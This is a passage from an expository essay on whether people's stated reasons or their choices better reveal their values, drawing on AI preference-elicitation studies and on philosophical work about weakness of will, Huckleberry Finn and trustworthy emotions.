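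Liscio and colleagues justify letting stated reasons override choices by citing the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that valuing something involves treating it as a reason when you decide. On this view, if the resident valued low costs, costs would have come up in her thinking and so in her explanation. Liscio and colleagues limit the claim to choices that people make by deliberating about their values, which leaves out values people cannot articulate. If the resident cared deeply about cooperation but had no words for it, the method would treat her silence as a correction and cut cooperation's score from 100 to 30.

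### How well did the methods do?

Two evaluators who knew the survey read participants' points and reasons without seeing the methods' results. For pairs of values, they judged which mattered more to the person, or said that the two mattered equally or that there was too little information to tell. The combined method matched their judgments 2.64 times as often as the method that used only points.

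That difference is large, but there are reasons to interpret it cautiously. Counting the values in people's written reasons did nearly as well as the combined method, so the points added little. The points-only method was also a weak baseline. Because the starting matrix linked cost-effectiveness to all six policies, this method ranked cost-effectiveness first or tied for first for everyone, however they divided their points. A better way of translating points into values might have narrowed the gap.

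The evaluators also often disagreed with each other. They gave the same answer in 122 of the 269 comparisons that both judged, or 45%. Their kappa was 0.247, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. This implies that chance alone would have produced agreement in about 27% of the comparisons. The figure of 2.64 comes only from the 122 comparisons on which they agreed. Participants may well have stated their values most plainly in those cases, which would favor any method that used their words.

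The choice of method would have mattered to the municipality, because leadership ranked on average at or near the bottom of the five values when judged by the points, but first when judged by the written reasons. Of the 458 mentions of leadership, 349 came from people explaining why they supported a policy called "The municipality takes the lead and unburdens you." Some of them may have cared about leadership, while others may have repeated the policy's wording because it was the easiest thing to write.

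Liscio and colleagues also tried using conflicts to decide whom to question further. They trained a language model to recognize values in the written reasons, and at each round gave it the correct labels for the 39 people whose words and points seemed to disagree most. This worked no better than picking people at random. Many of the apparent conflicts came from people who had written so little that most of their values were tied in the ranking based on words, and nearly any choice looks inconsistent with such a ranking.

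### Why words won here and choices won with lotteries

Ellis and Huang found that people's choices were more useful to an AI than their written instructions, while Liscio and colleagues found that respondents' words were more useful than their choices in the Dutch survey. These results are compatible because Ellis and Huang checked predictions against each person's next choices, while Liscio and colleagues checked rankings against a reader's opinion of the person.

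Each of these measures favors the evidence it most resembles. A reader judging what a resident cares about will rely heavily on what the resident says she cares about. If she has misdescribed herself, a method that relies on the same statement will make the same mistake as the reader and be scored as correct. The lottery test favored choices instead, because it rewarded an AI for copying people's habits, including their mistakes.

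The two teams' results might have gone the other way if each had used the other's measure, though nobody has run either comparison. The Dutch participants' points would probably have predicted well how they would divide another 100 points, and readers who saw both the instructions and the lottery choices might have relied mainly on the instructions.

The gap between what someone says and what she chooses depends on how researchers measure it. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared what people said they wanted from AI responses with what they rewarded. Their reasons were a better guide to the qualities they perceived in a response than to the features researchers had measured. Ruth's explanation could work the same way. If someone counted jokes, Meg would score higher and Ruth would seem wrong about herself. But if Ruth rated how funny her friends are on the afternoons she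 spends with them, Colin might score higher, because she laughs more easily when she is relaxed. Her explanation would then accurately describe what she experiences but leave out the reason for it.

The same study found that people differed in what they rewarded, but that a short record of one person's ratings gave poorly reproducible estimates of how much each feature mattered to her. This is a problem when combining evidence about a single person, because a mismatch between her words and her choices may be partly due to having too few choices to analyze.

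A useful yardstick also depends on what the estimate is for. The Japanese railway wanted to know how many people would buy tickets, so ticket sales are the right test, even if some passengers later wish they had driven. A municipality may care more about reasons, because a resident who opposes wind turbines for the sake of the landscape might accept them elsewhere, while one who objects to the cost would not. Someone trying to help Ruth could find out weeks later how happy she is with her choice, as Wilson and colleagues did with people who had taken posters home. That test is also indirect, since people can be content with choices that go against something they care about, but it doesn't automatically favor either what people say or what they choose.

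Liscio and colleagues think the best check would have been to consult the participants. That would have caught cases where an annotator or a language model had misread someone's reasons. It might not have caught participants' own mistakes, because a resident who sincerely believed the wrong explanation when she wrote it might well confirm it when she saw it again.

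## Can a value inferred from behavior be put into words for its owner to judge?

Showing someone her own explanation a second time is a weak test of it. We would learn more by showing her something she hasn't already said, such as a description of her values that someone else worked out from her choices.

An observer looks for a pattern in a person's choices, expresses it as a sentence or a graph, and shows it to her. She accepts, corrects or rejects it, and the observer uses her answer to make a better guess, which she judges in turn. Ruth's colleague might notice that she visits Colin after bad weeks at work, and suggest that she values company that asks nothing of her. Ruth might say "yes, exactly." Or she might say that this is nearly right, but that she is happy to help Colin with his garden, and that after a week like that she can't bear people asking how she is. Her correction would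 be especially useful because the colleague could hardly have guessed it.

The loop gives people names for considerations that they can then weigh fairly accurately, as Morris and colleagues' participants did. It also lets them say whether a pattern in their behavior reflects something they care about or a habit they regret.

### Choices and rules at a food charity

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) tried a version of this loop with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity. Shops with food about to expire call the charity, which picks an organization to receive it and finds a volunteer to drive it there. Staff picked the recipients by hand, often based on convenience, and 20% of the organizations were getting 70% of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm to recommend recipients. Lee and colleagues asked staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organizations how the algorithm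 should choose.

Each participant first answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organizations should get a donation. The questions described each organization by facts such as its travel time from the donor, the poverty rate in its neighborhood, how many clients it served and how long ago it last received food. A computer model then estimated how much weight the person gave each fact. In a second session, participants wrote their own rule by assigning points to the same facts, tried it on a few pairs and adjusted it. Thirteen participants later answered another 50 to 100 questions to retrain their models.

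Fifteen people completed the final comparison. They answered 50 new questions, which the researchers used to test both the trained model and the written rule. A researcher then showed each person the two as graphs labeled only "Model X" and "Model Y," and went through every case where the graphs' answers differed from each other or from the person's. Participants picked the one that better represented their thinking before learning which was which.

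Ten participants chose the model trained on their choices. These models also matched the new answers better overall, and some participants thought the models weighed the facts with more nuance. The other five kept their written rules. For four of them, the rule was better at including what mattered and ignoring what didn't. For example, a trained model might give more points to larger organizations even though its owner didn't think they deserved extra points.

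The fifth was the director of a shelter and food pantry. The trained model predicted 90% of his new answers and his own rule predicted only 76%, but he kept the rule. He thought policy should come from principles instead of case-by-case decisions, and he saw the mismatch as evidence of errors in his individual answers. A system designed to maximize predictive accuracy would have used the model instead of his rule.

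Unlike the shelter director, one member of the charity's staff kept the model of her choices over her written rule. Her rule favored organizations in poor areas, while her choices favored short journeys, because the questions made her think about the daily running of the service. She liked the rule as a way of pushing herself beyond that kind of thinking, but she decided that travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. An observer could not have predicted from the gap between rule and choices which one each of them would side with.

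Ten of the 15 people preferred the trained model to their written rule, but not necessarily because they trusted their choices over their words. Many had worked on the trained model most recently, so it may just have been more up to date. The two methods also influenced each other. One volunteer had sometimes favored large organizations and sometimes small ones, decided while writing the rule that size shouldn't matter, and then tried to answer the next set of questions accordingly, so the trained model partly learned from the rule. Removing the labels may not have hidden which model was which either, since the written rules often moved in steps and the trained models in straight lines.

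Both methods also used a fixed list of facts that the researchers compiled from earlier interviews. The staff member who sided with her choices pointed out that a computer would never know that somebody at one organization loves peaches and makes peach pies. If she cared about sending peaches there, neither graph could have shown it.

The individual models then voted on where donations should go, and the staff's models held 46% of the votes. When Lee and colleagues tested this system on 1,760 past donations, it sent more food to poor areas than the staff had, and the journeys were slightly shorter.

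### When a language model suggests the criterion

Language models can suggest considerations that nobody has listed. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) asked 21 people to teach an AI what they meant by "respectful" behavior. Participants watched clips of a blue character collecting apples in a simple computer world, where it and three other characters each owned an orchard. They said whether the blue character had been respectful, and why. A language model then suggested features each person might be basing these judgments on, and others they could consider. Participants replied to the suggestions and could revise their earlier answers. Finally, the system had them judge the clip it could classify with the least confidence, and used the whole conversation to classify new clips.

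Nine other people did the same with dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should put at risk. Blair and colleagues compared their system with one that saw people's judgments and explanations but didn't make suggestions, and with a small neural network trained on more of each person's judgments:

| Method | Examples per person | Respect | Car dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation with suggestions | 4 or 6 | 68% | 65% |
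| Explanations without suggestions | 4 or 6 | 59% | 53% |
| Neural network | 30 | 59% | 79% |

Guessing would score 50%. The conversation did best on respect, which people understood very differently. They used 12 criteria in total, and only two people used the same set. One person cared only whether the blue character stayed in its own orchard, while three others used seven criteria each. People agreed more about the car dilemmas, where the neural network did much better, though it needed five times as many examples.

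But the suggestions may have improved the scores partly by changing the participants. People labeled the test clips after the conversation, and Blair and colleagues report that the system's alternatives led five of the 21 to reconsider what they meant by respect. Suppose a woman had never thought about litter until she was asked in that conversation whether collecting garbage was respectful. If she then started counting it as respectful, a system with a record of the conversation would predict her labels better than one without. Blair and colleagues see such changes as a benefit of reflection, and they may be right, but we can't tell from these accuracy figures how much of the improvement came from learning what participants already meant by respect rather than changing it.

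### Turning a pile of choices into principles

AI companies train chatbots on large collections of people's choices between pairs of answers, usually with no record of why people made them. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a method for recovering possible reasons. A language model proposes principles that would explain a sample of the choices. The method groups similar principles, keeps one from each group, tests them and discards those that do badly. The remaining principles form a short list called a constitution. To evaluate the list, researchers give it to a language model and count how often the model makes the same choices as the people.

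*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on three collections of choices, using six language models. On average, a model given the list matched 64.5% of the choices that had not been used to write it. Discarding weak principles early and rewriting mediocre ones based on the cases they got wrong raised this only to 65.5%.

A list also doesn't specify how to choose when its principles conflict. Suppose the principles are that answers should be accurate, brief and friendly, and one answer is more accurate while the other is briefer and friendlier. The second answer satisfies more principles, but the first is better if accuracy takes priority. A language model's decisions agreed with a simple count of principles only 73% of the time with the original lists, and 78% with the improved lists.

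Even a single principle can be ambiguous. When two different language models both rated one of the original principles as applicable, they agreed about 72% of the time on which answer it favored. The same model, asked twice, picked the same answer about 81% of the time. Different models also produced different principles from the same choices, and the resulting lists could be about equally accurate. So, as with the models of kidney decisions, a description can predict well without being the only plausible one.

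This is a problem for the loop because a person may approve a sentence without approving what an AI will do with it. Ruth might agree that she values company that asks nothing of her. One AI might then suggest a film with Meg, because Ruth wouldn't have to talk, and another might rule Meg out. Going through particular cases, as Lee and colleagues did, would show Ruth what she was agreeing to.

Clifford and colleagues studied how well principles reconstruct people's choices, but did not study whether those people would accept the principles. A list of principles drawn from thousands of people's choices may not describe any one person, so confirming it would require asking them individually.

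### Asking what a person pays attention to

An interview can also help people find the words. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, found that people asked about their values usually answer with goals, rules or slogans. Their chatbot instead asks what someone pays attention to when making a choice. A woman picking a restaurant for dinner with an old friend might check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion reflects something she cherishes. Klingefjord and colleagues define a value as a set of criteria like the second, excluding merely practical ones.

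They tested the method, called moral graph elicitation, on 500 Americans representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant considered how a chatbot should answer one difficult question, such as one from a Christian girl thinking about having an abortion. If someone answered with a slogan like "Abortion is murder," the interviewer could ask what good thing the rule was meant to protect. It could also ask about a time the person had lived by the value, or someone they admired for it.

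The interviewer then wrote a card listing what the person attended to, and the person could edit it until they were satisfied. A card can include feelings as well as reasons. One sample card about honesty lists "sensations of openness or constriction" as signs of whether the speaker fully endorses what she is saying. Ruth's card might mention her shoulders dropping when she sits down in Colin's kitchen.

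Almost all participants (97%) ended up with a card, and 89.1% felt that the process represented them well. Participants also read stories about people moving from one value to another and said whether the person had become wiser. Their answers produced the moral graph, a map of which values they considered wiser in which situations. When participants saw where their own value was on the graph, 89% thought its position was fair.

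However, the AI model GPT-4 wrote those stories and was told to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that this could bias the results, and that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. They also relied on people's accounts of their choices. A participant who misremembered why she had chosen something could have approved a clear and moving card that misdescribed what she valued.

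An interview can also produce a good description of someone that does little to help predict what she would do. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026), an AI interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each. The participants then answered 25 dilemmas, and GPT-5 predicted their answers. It got 40.0% right with the full interview and 39.2% with no information about the person. Picking the most popular answer every time would have scored 40.7%.

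For 85% of the wrong predictions on multiple-choice dilemmas, another AI model found nothing in the interview that distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives. The interviews were still informative about personality, since the tailored follow-up questions raised GPT-5's success at guessing people's self-reported personality types from 33% to 54%. A participant might have recognized herself in everything the interviewer wrote, even if none of it settled whether she would report a friend for cheating.

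Su and colleagues recommend asking about past behavior in situations that closely resemble the decisions of interest. They tried something similar, asking four fixed questions on subjects such as a forced compromise, but this didn't improve the predictions. Klingefjord and colleagues' questions about particular choices are closer to the recommendation, but nobody has tested their cards in the same way.

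### Recognition or suggestion?

When Ruth says "yes, exactly," she may be recognizing something true about herself, or she may just like how it sounds. We can't tell which from her confidence, because the choice blindness experiments showed that people will sometimes explain choices they never made.

Charles Taylor's view that putting a feeling into words helps to shape it raises a deeper difficulty. His 1977 essay *What Is Human Agency?* describes someone trying to resist rich desserts. He might think that giving in is degrading because he would be letting his appetite rule him, or he might think only that the cake will damage his health and deprive him of other pleasures. A pill that made cake harmless would solve the second problem but not the first. If he had been only vaguely uneasy before, choosing one of these descriptions might help to determine which problem he has.

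If Taylor is right, the colleague's sentence could make Ruth care about undemanding company more clearly and deliberately than before. There may be no complete answer to whether the sentence was true all along. But Taylor also thinks that a description can distort what a person cares about, so some sentences Ruth accepts may be better than others.

How much the colleague learns from Ruth's "yes" depends on how likely Ruth is to accept a false description. Suppose the colleague thinks the description has a 50% chance of being right, and Ruth would accept a true description 90% of the time. If she would also accept a false one 60% of the time, her agreement raises the probability only to 60%. If she would accept a false one 15% of the time, it rises to 86%. The colleague would learn nothing from her agreement with a description vague enough to fit anyone, like a horoscope.

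We could estimate how easily people accept false descriptions by including decoys. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, did something similar with 20 people who had chatted with an AI companion for several weeks and completed a questionnaire about their values. The participants read four sets of AI-written answers to questions about love, wealth and other subjects, and rated how well each set matched what they would say themselves. They didn't know how the AI had produced each set. On a scale from 0 to 100, the answers based on their chats scored 77 and those based on their questionnaires scored 73. Answers that were not personalized scored 51, and answers written for someone with the opposite outlook scored 35.

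So participants weren't accepting every description. But a decoy with the opposite personality is easy to spot. A better decoy would describe a real person who resembled the participant in most ways.

Yun and colleagues also asked participants to choose between two unlabeled charts of their values, one based on their questionnaire and the other inferred by an AI from their chats. Fifteen of the 20 preferred the questionnaire chart. This might mean that the AI had misunderstood them, especially since some had mostly talked about work. But someone who had described her values wrongly in the questionnaire might well prefer the chart that repeated her mistake. Yun and colleagues say they measured whether people felt understood, not whether the AI had understood them.

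Another check is to test the description on choices recorded before the person saw it, since it can't have influenced those. If Blair and colleagues had collected half of their labels before the conversation, they could have seen how much of the improvement came from people changing their minds.

A stronger test would randomly assign people to read either the description inferred from their choices or a plausible false one, and then observe what they chose. If both groups' choices shifted equally toward the description they had read, the descriptions would be working mainly by suggestion. The researchers would have to tell participants the truth afterwards, and should follow up some weeks later. In the Singapore choice blindness study, the shift in people's preferences did not last that long.

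Ruth could also look for evidence the colleague didn't have. She might remember that she has always gone to the one hairdresser who doesn't chat. But once she has the sentence in mind, such memories may come too easily. Su and colleagues saw a similar problem when they had an AI model search their interview transcripts. When the model knew what participants had answered, it found supporting evidence for 63% of a sample of correct predictions but only 15% of wrong ones, which made the transcripts look useful. When it didn't know the answers, GPT-5's predictions were about as accurate where the model found evidence as where it found none. So Ruth should look just as hard for afternoons that don't fit, such as the ones when she came home from Colin's feeling worse.

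### Patients who can no longer answer

An unconscious patient can't tell her doctors whether they have understood her. In many places, a relative must try to choose what she would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that her decision should be followed. Relatives often answer the factual question incorrectly, and *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* notes that many find the responsibility very stressful. Written instructions would help, but according to *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, most people don't leave any, and those that exist often don't cover the situation that arises.

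Some ethicists have proposed a patient preference predictor, an algorithm that would estimate what a patient wants from the known preferences of people of similar age, sex and background. Critics replied that such data might have nothing to do with a particular patient's values or reasons. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) responded by proposing a language model trained on material from the patient's own life, such as earlier treatment decisions. They argue that its predictions could be more accurate and would better reflect the patient's own values.

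A personalized predictor could pick up values that a patient had never put into words. But *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes an objection that applies however much personal data the predictor has. The predictor reconstructs what the patient probably wanted, which is different from a preference that she formed, thought about and authorized others to act on.

This objection shows what doctors lose when the patient can't respond. It doesn't show that they should prefer a husband's guess to the algorithm's, because his guess is a reconstruction too. Suppose a man has refused strong painkillers all his life, and a predictor infers that he would also refuse them in his last week of life. He may have wanted to keep a clear head, which might still matter to him. Or he may have been afraid of addiction, which would hardly be a concern now. His past refusals fit both explanations.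 If someone had shown him the prediction while he was well, he could have said which explanation was right, and whether he wanted his doctors to use such predictions at all.

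## When people act against what they endorse, which shows their values?

Suppose the man had looked at the prediction and said, "That's what I always do, but I think it's foolish." His choices would then conflict with what he endorses on reflection, and his doctors would have to decide which to follow. They would first need to know why he acts against his own opinion, because some possible reasons have little to do with his values.

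### Why people act against their own opinions

Daniel, a builder, says he ought to stop eating meat. Every Friday he buys a bacon roll from a van by the building site and eats it with the rest of the crew.

He may lack options. If the van sells nothing else and he has ten minutes for lunch, what he buys on Fridays reveals little about how he ranks bacon against other food. Adding a decent bean roll to the menu at the same price would show whether this was the reason.

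Or he may falsely believe, for example, that nobody can do heavy work without meat. If so, his order should change once he accepts a correction.

Daniel may also say he ought to give up meat only because saying so sounds good. To check, an observer could compare what he tells his vegan girlfriend with what he writes in an anonymous survey. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* describes a subtler hypothetical case, in which Joseph freely picks one option after supposedly judging another to be better. Joseph may think his choice is better for him and mean only that most people would call the other one better. If Daniel is like Joseph, he is sincerely reporting what most people would say rather than his own view. Asking whether he would regret never giving up meat might get closer to what he himself thinks.

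Habit is another possibility, and psychologists have a test for it. *The rat-a-gorical imperative* (Greene, 2017) describes how a hungry rat learns to press a lever for food. An experimenter then feeds the rat until it loses interest in food. Under some conditions, the rat still presses the lever when it is put back. Daniel could be tested in a similar way by giving him a large breakfast. If he buys the roll anyway and throws half of it away, he probably isn't buying it because he wants to eat it.

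In weakness of will, which philosophers also call akrasia, someone does what he judges to be worse at the time. Timing can help to identify it. In *Empirically-Informed Approaches to Weakness of Will*, a round-table discussion, Nora Heinzelmann argues that delay discounting can predict when a person's preferences will reverse. In a common version of the theory, a reward worth A that is D days away has a present value of:

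V = A / (1 + kD)

Here k measures impatience. Suppose k is 1, the roll is worth 10 when Daniel eats it on Friday, and the satisfaction of having kept to his principle is worth 20 when he feels it on Sunday.

| When he decides | Value of the roll | Value of keeping to his principle |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| Thursday | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Friday | 10.0 | 6.7 |

If Daniel orders beans when he has to choose on Monday, orders bacon when he chooses on Friday, and regrets the bacon by Sunday, weakness of will is a good explanation. But Neil Levy argues that a weak-willed person's judgment shifts, so Daniel might sincerely think on Friday that one bacon roll does no harm. Someone who asked him only then would find no conflict between his judgment and his choice, so it is worth asking him on several days.

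Finally, Daniel may value eating what the crew eats without having recognized it. A big breakfast wouldn't put him off then, so the test for habit would give the wrong answer. It would help to see whether he still buys a bacon roll when he is at the van alone, as he would out of habit. It would also help to see what he does when the others go for kebabs. If he cares about eating with the crew, he would go with them, and would plan to do so on Monday as well as on Friday. He might recognize this explanation if someone suggested it, but he might also agree only because it was suggested.

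Several of these causes can operate at once. A false belief or a short menu has a fairly obvious remedy. Weakness of will and unrecognized values are harder to address because they can look alike but call for opposite responses. Someone who thinks Daniel is weak-willed will help him resist the roll, while someone who thinks he has an unrecognized value will question whether he should resist it.

### The case for endorsement

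The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* gives the best-known argument for siding with what people endorse. People have first-order desires, such as wanting a drug, and higher-order desires about which desires to have or act on. Frankfurt's unwilling addict craves the drug but also wants to stay off it, and he wants to act on the second desire. A Pomona College course page quotes Frankfurt's remark that the addict can meaningfully say he is moved by "a force other than his own".

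Frankfurt compares him with a "wanton" addict, who may have the same conflicting desires but doesn't care which one he acts on, and with a willing addict, who is content to act on his craving. All three might take the drug equally often. As with the three readings of Ruth's bus journeys, behavior alone wouldn't distinguish them, but a doctor who knew about their higher-order desires would have reason to treat them differently.

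But a higher-order desire is still only a desire. If the addict's craving has no special authority, it isn't clear why his desire to be rid of it should have any. Appealing to a third desire that approves of the second would only postpone the question.

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, tries to avoid this by distinguishing desires from evaluations. A person's valuational system is what he uses to judge what is best to do, all things considered, while his motivational system is whatever moves him to act. Watson imagines a squash player who is losing humiliatingly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet. The player sees no value in doing this, not even a slight value that other considerations outweigh.

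If Watson is right, the strength of a desire is a poor guide to how much someone values its object. An addict's craving could dominate his behavior even if he saw no value in the drug. This fits the evidence that people can want something badly without liking it. Treating the addict's evaluations as the guide to his values also gives him a way to object to his own behavior. He would lose that if his doctor treated every relapse as proof of what he valued.

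But people can learn their evaluations from a bad source. The addict might hate his craving because he knows it is harming his health. A gay man might hate his attraction to other men because his church taught him to, and his higher-order desire to be rid of it could be just as strong and sincere. An observer can't determine which man is mistaken from either Frankfurt's hierarchy or Watson's distinction alone.

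### Huckleberry Finn

The most discussed example on the other side comes from Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, in which Huck helps Jim escape from slavery on a raft down the Mississippi. Huck has never questioned slavery, so he believes he is robbing Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who has done him no harm. He is appalled when Jim says he will steal his own children out of slavery if he can't buy them. Huck sets off in a canoe to report Jim, who calls after him that Huck is his only friend. When two men hunting runaway slaves ask about the man on the raft, Huck tries to tell them the truth but can't get the words out. He says the man is white, and despises himself for being weak.

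Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, observes that all of Huck's reasons favor turning Jim in. He has arguments about property and about what he owes Miss Watson, and against them he has only a sick feeling when Jim thanks him. Someone who asked Huck for his reasons would therefore conclude that he should turn Jim in. Asking him what he wished he were like would do no better, since he wishes he had the courage to turn Jim in.

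Bennett interprets Huck as moved by sympathy, a feeling for Jim that involves no judgment about what is right. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly, in *Moral Worth*, thinks sympathy may not fully explain what Huck does. If Huck just can't bear to see a man in chains, he does the right thing by luck. But he has spent weeks with Jim, who shares his language, superstitions and ignorance, and has even surprised himself by apologizing to him. On Arpaly's reading, Huck is reluctant to betray Jim because he has come to see him as a person, although he has never put this into words and sincerely holds opinions that contradict it. His regard for Jim would then be an inarticulate value.

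If Huck is merely squeamish, he should find it easier to betray Jim when he doesn't have to watch. Later in the novel, when Jim is no longer with him, Huck writes a letter telling Miss Watson where to find Jim, then tears it up. This fits Arpaly's reading better, but Huck tears up the letter after remembering Jim's kindness, so sympathy could still explain it.

Other philosophers give Huck less credit. James Montmarquet claims that Huck deserves no praise because he doesn't believe he ought to help Jim, though *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) disputes this. *Can there be 'unprincipled virtue'?* argues that Arpaly mistakes a partial, provisional commitment to principles for a response that involves no reflection. If that applies to Huck, he may already half endorse what he does, and his case is less clearly one of feeling overriding principle. Whether he deserves praise matters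 less here, because he could value Jim's friendship without deserving praise for acting on it.

### Quitting against one's best judgment

*Acting Rationally* (2019) summarizes another of Arpaly's examples, from a 2000 article, that is closer to ordinary life. Emily has always judged that she should get a PhD in chemistry. Once in the program, she becomes restless and sad. The research doesn't suit her talents, and she is very unlike the students who enjoy it. She registers these things but ignores them when she thinks about whether to stay. One day she quits on impulse and calls herself lazy and irrational.

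Arpaly thinks Emily acts more rationally by quitting than she would by staying, because her feelings respond to good reasons that her deliberation leaves out. *Rational Akrasia* (2009) quotes Arpaly's general claim that following one's best judgment can make a person "significantly irrational", even though acting against it would make her "only trivially so".

Emily could hardly use this as advice, because she can't sensibly decide to act against her best judgment while still accepting it. But a friend who noticed that she was miserable in the lab and cheerful when she taught undergraduates could have mentioned it before she quit, and she could have considered it openly.

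Arpaly specifies Emily's reasons, but a real observer sees only that a student has quit and calls herself lazy. The student may be avoiding difficult work, in which case her description is right. To apply the lesson to a real student, an observer has to find out whether her feelings vary with the features of the program that make it bad for her.

### When is a feeling evidence of a value?

Jones (2003), in *Emotion, Weakness of Will, and the Normative Conception of Agency*, argues that emotions sometimes alert people to real reasons that they can't articulate, even when they justifiably believe that no such reasons exist. But Jones also thinks that rational agents have to monitor their feelings and habits and correct the ones that lead them astray, not just have feelings that happen to be accurate. According to Jones, someone who does this can express her commitment to reason more fully by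 following a feeling than by following a judgment that she would distrust if she examined it properly.

Railton (2014), in *The affective dog and its rational tale*, describes the emotional system as a flexible learning system that keeps updating its estimates of what is good or bad, which could explain how a feeling comes to be accurate about something a person has never thought through. Greene recounts Railton's example of a defense lawyer in a murder trial who has strong evidence but a growing sense that she is failing to reach the jury. She abandons her usual detached manner, speaks from the heart and wins. The jurors had found her cold and condescending, and years in court had made her sensitive to signs of this that she couldn't at first identify.

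Railton also defends people who condemn the siblings in a story that psychologists often use. In the story, a brother and sister have sex once, use birth control and come to no harm. Most people condemn them but struggle to say why. Railton thinks the siblings were still reckless to risk their relationship. People who can't explain their disapproval may be responding to that risk.

But prejudices and phobias also feel like responses to something real. Arpaly mentions people with liberal opinions who cross the road when someone of another race approaches. Like Huck, they act against their principles, but their principles are better than their feelings. A theory that credited Huck's reluctance just because it was a feeling would have to credit their feelings too.

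Greene suggests looking at how someone acquired the feeling. A trustworthy feeling requires good data, meaning experience representative of the situations where the person will rely on that feeling. It also requires good training, meaning feedback that matches what she cares about. Someone who learned to fish in the Caribbean may do well in the Mediterranean but not through a hole in the ice in Manitoba. If she cares about tasty fish but her instructor praises large catches, she will learn to want large fish instead.

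This helps to explain what goes wrong in a phobia. If a dog bit a woman when she was four and she has avoided dogs ever since, her fear is based on one experience, and she has missed others that might have corrected it. Someone who grew up among people who feared another group may have learned to fear that group without ever meeting its members. He may also have won approval for showing his fear, which is bad training if he cares about treating people fairly.

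Huck has feelings on both sides, because his guilt is a feeling too. He learned the guilt from a slave-owning town that taught him to regard Jim as property, while his affection comes from weeks of living with Jim. By Greene's criteria, the affection is better evidence about Jim, and an observer could conclude this without first deciding whether feelings are better than principles. But someone still has to decide what counts as good training, and a slave owner would think the town had trained Huck well.

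Railton accepts that unrepresentative or biased experience produces unreliable feelings, and Greene describes their disagreement as one of emphasis. Greene is less optimistic because moral controversies often arise between groups that have learned opposing reactions. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* argues that philosophers need grounds for trusting an intuition beyond the fact that a sophisticated learning system produced it. *The Tracking Dogma in the Philosophy of Emotion* (Morag, 2017) goes further, arguing that most emotions are insensitive to the circumstances that supposedly elicit them. If so, even Emily's sadness might have had little to do with chemistry, and her friend would have to check before using it as evidence.

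Hutton (2025) argues in *Unreliable emotions and ethical knowledge* that people can gain ethical knowledge from unreliable emotions if they learn to notice warning signs, such as bad moods, other people's reactions, and negative feelings about one's own emotion. A man who flinches at a stranger and is immediately ashamed of it has a reason not to trust the flinch. Hutton makes this argument about moderately virtuous people, and that starting point matters. The same signs would have misled Huck, who was ashamed of helping Jim and would have been told by almost everyone in his town that he should be.

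### Automatic responses that people disown

The philosopher Tamar Gendler introduced the word "alief" in 2008 for an automatic response that can conflict with what someone believes. For example, a tourist on a glass walkway above a canyon believes it will hold her, but her stomach lurches and she edges back. Her alief combines an impression of height, a feeling of fear and an urge to get off, and it persists despite her belief.

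The concept lets an observer take someone's response seriously without assuming that it reveals a belief or a value. The tourist would probably pay for help in ignoring her fear. A man may flinch at someone of another race even though he neither believes the person is dangerous nor wants to avoid them. A system that recorded these reactions as preferences would steer the tourist away from the view and the man away from neighbors of other races.

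Aliefs often depend on how things look, so an observer can test for one by changing something's appearance, leaving what matters unchanged, and seeing whether the response goes away. For example, a carpet over the glass might calm the tourist without making the walkway any safer. Ruth's fondness for Colin's company survived a rough version of this test, because she kept visiting after he moved across town.

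However, people can disown a response they should keep. Huck disowns his reluctance to betray Jim at least as firmly as the tourist disowns her fear. Calling a response an alief describes how it works, but someone still has to decide whether to correct it or learn from it.

### Observers find the self they approve of

When people say that someone's impulse or principle is "the real him", they may be expressing their own morality. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) asked people which behaviors reflected a person's true self. In their first study, people were more likely to see the true self in behavior they considered morally good than in behavior they considered bad. The second study found the same effect and showed that it depended on the observer's own values. A third found that the effect did not depend on whether a belief or a feeling caused the behavior.

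In one case of this kind, a Christian man is attracted to other men but believes that homosexuality is wrong. Liberals were more likely to say that the attraction was part of his true self, and conservatives were more likely to say that the belief was. Both groups had the same information about him, so the difference came from their own moral views.

Lee and Feldman repeated the first two studies in 2025. According to FORRT's *Value Judgments and the True Self*, an entry in an atlas of replications, they again found that people see a change for the better as more reflective of someone's true self than a change for the worse. But the effect was smaller: the share of the variation in answers it explained fell from 0.39 to 0.20. Critics have also questioned whether the idea of a good true self is common to all cultures, a dispute Strohminger takes up in *A friendly desultory philippic*.

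Psychologists have found a similar bias in judgments about what people value and whether they have shown weakness of will, so diagnosing a conflict may be less neutral than it seems. A vegetarian who watches Daniel at the van may think he is failing to live up to his principles, while a butcher may think he has kept a sensible appetite despite his girlfriend's opinions.

It also means that a designer can't show that a rule for settling conflicts is fair by checking whether its results feel right in a few examples. In Yudkowsky's story, Fred hates Steve but believes that hatred is never a reason to kill. Most readers will accept a rule that puts Fred's principle above his hatred, because they agree with the principle. But under the same rule, Huck should turn Jim over to the slave hunters. Yudkowsky's proposal might still save Jim, since it also takes into account what Huck would want if he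 knew more, but the part about becoming the person he wishes he were would favor turning Jim in.

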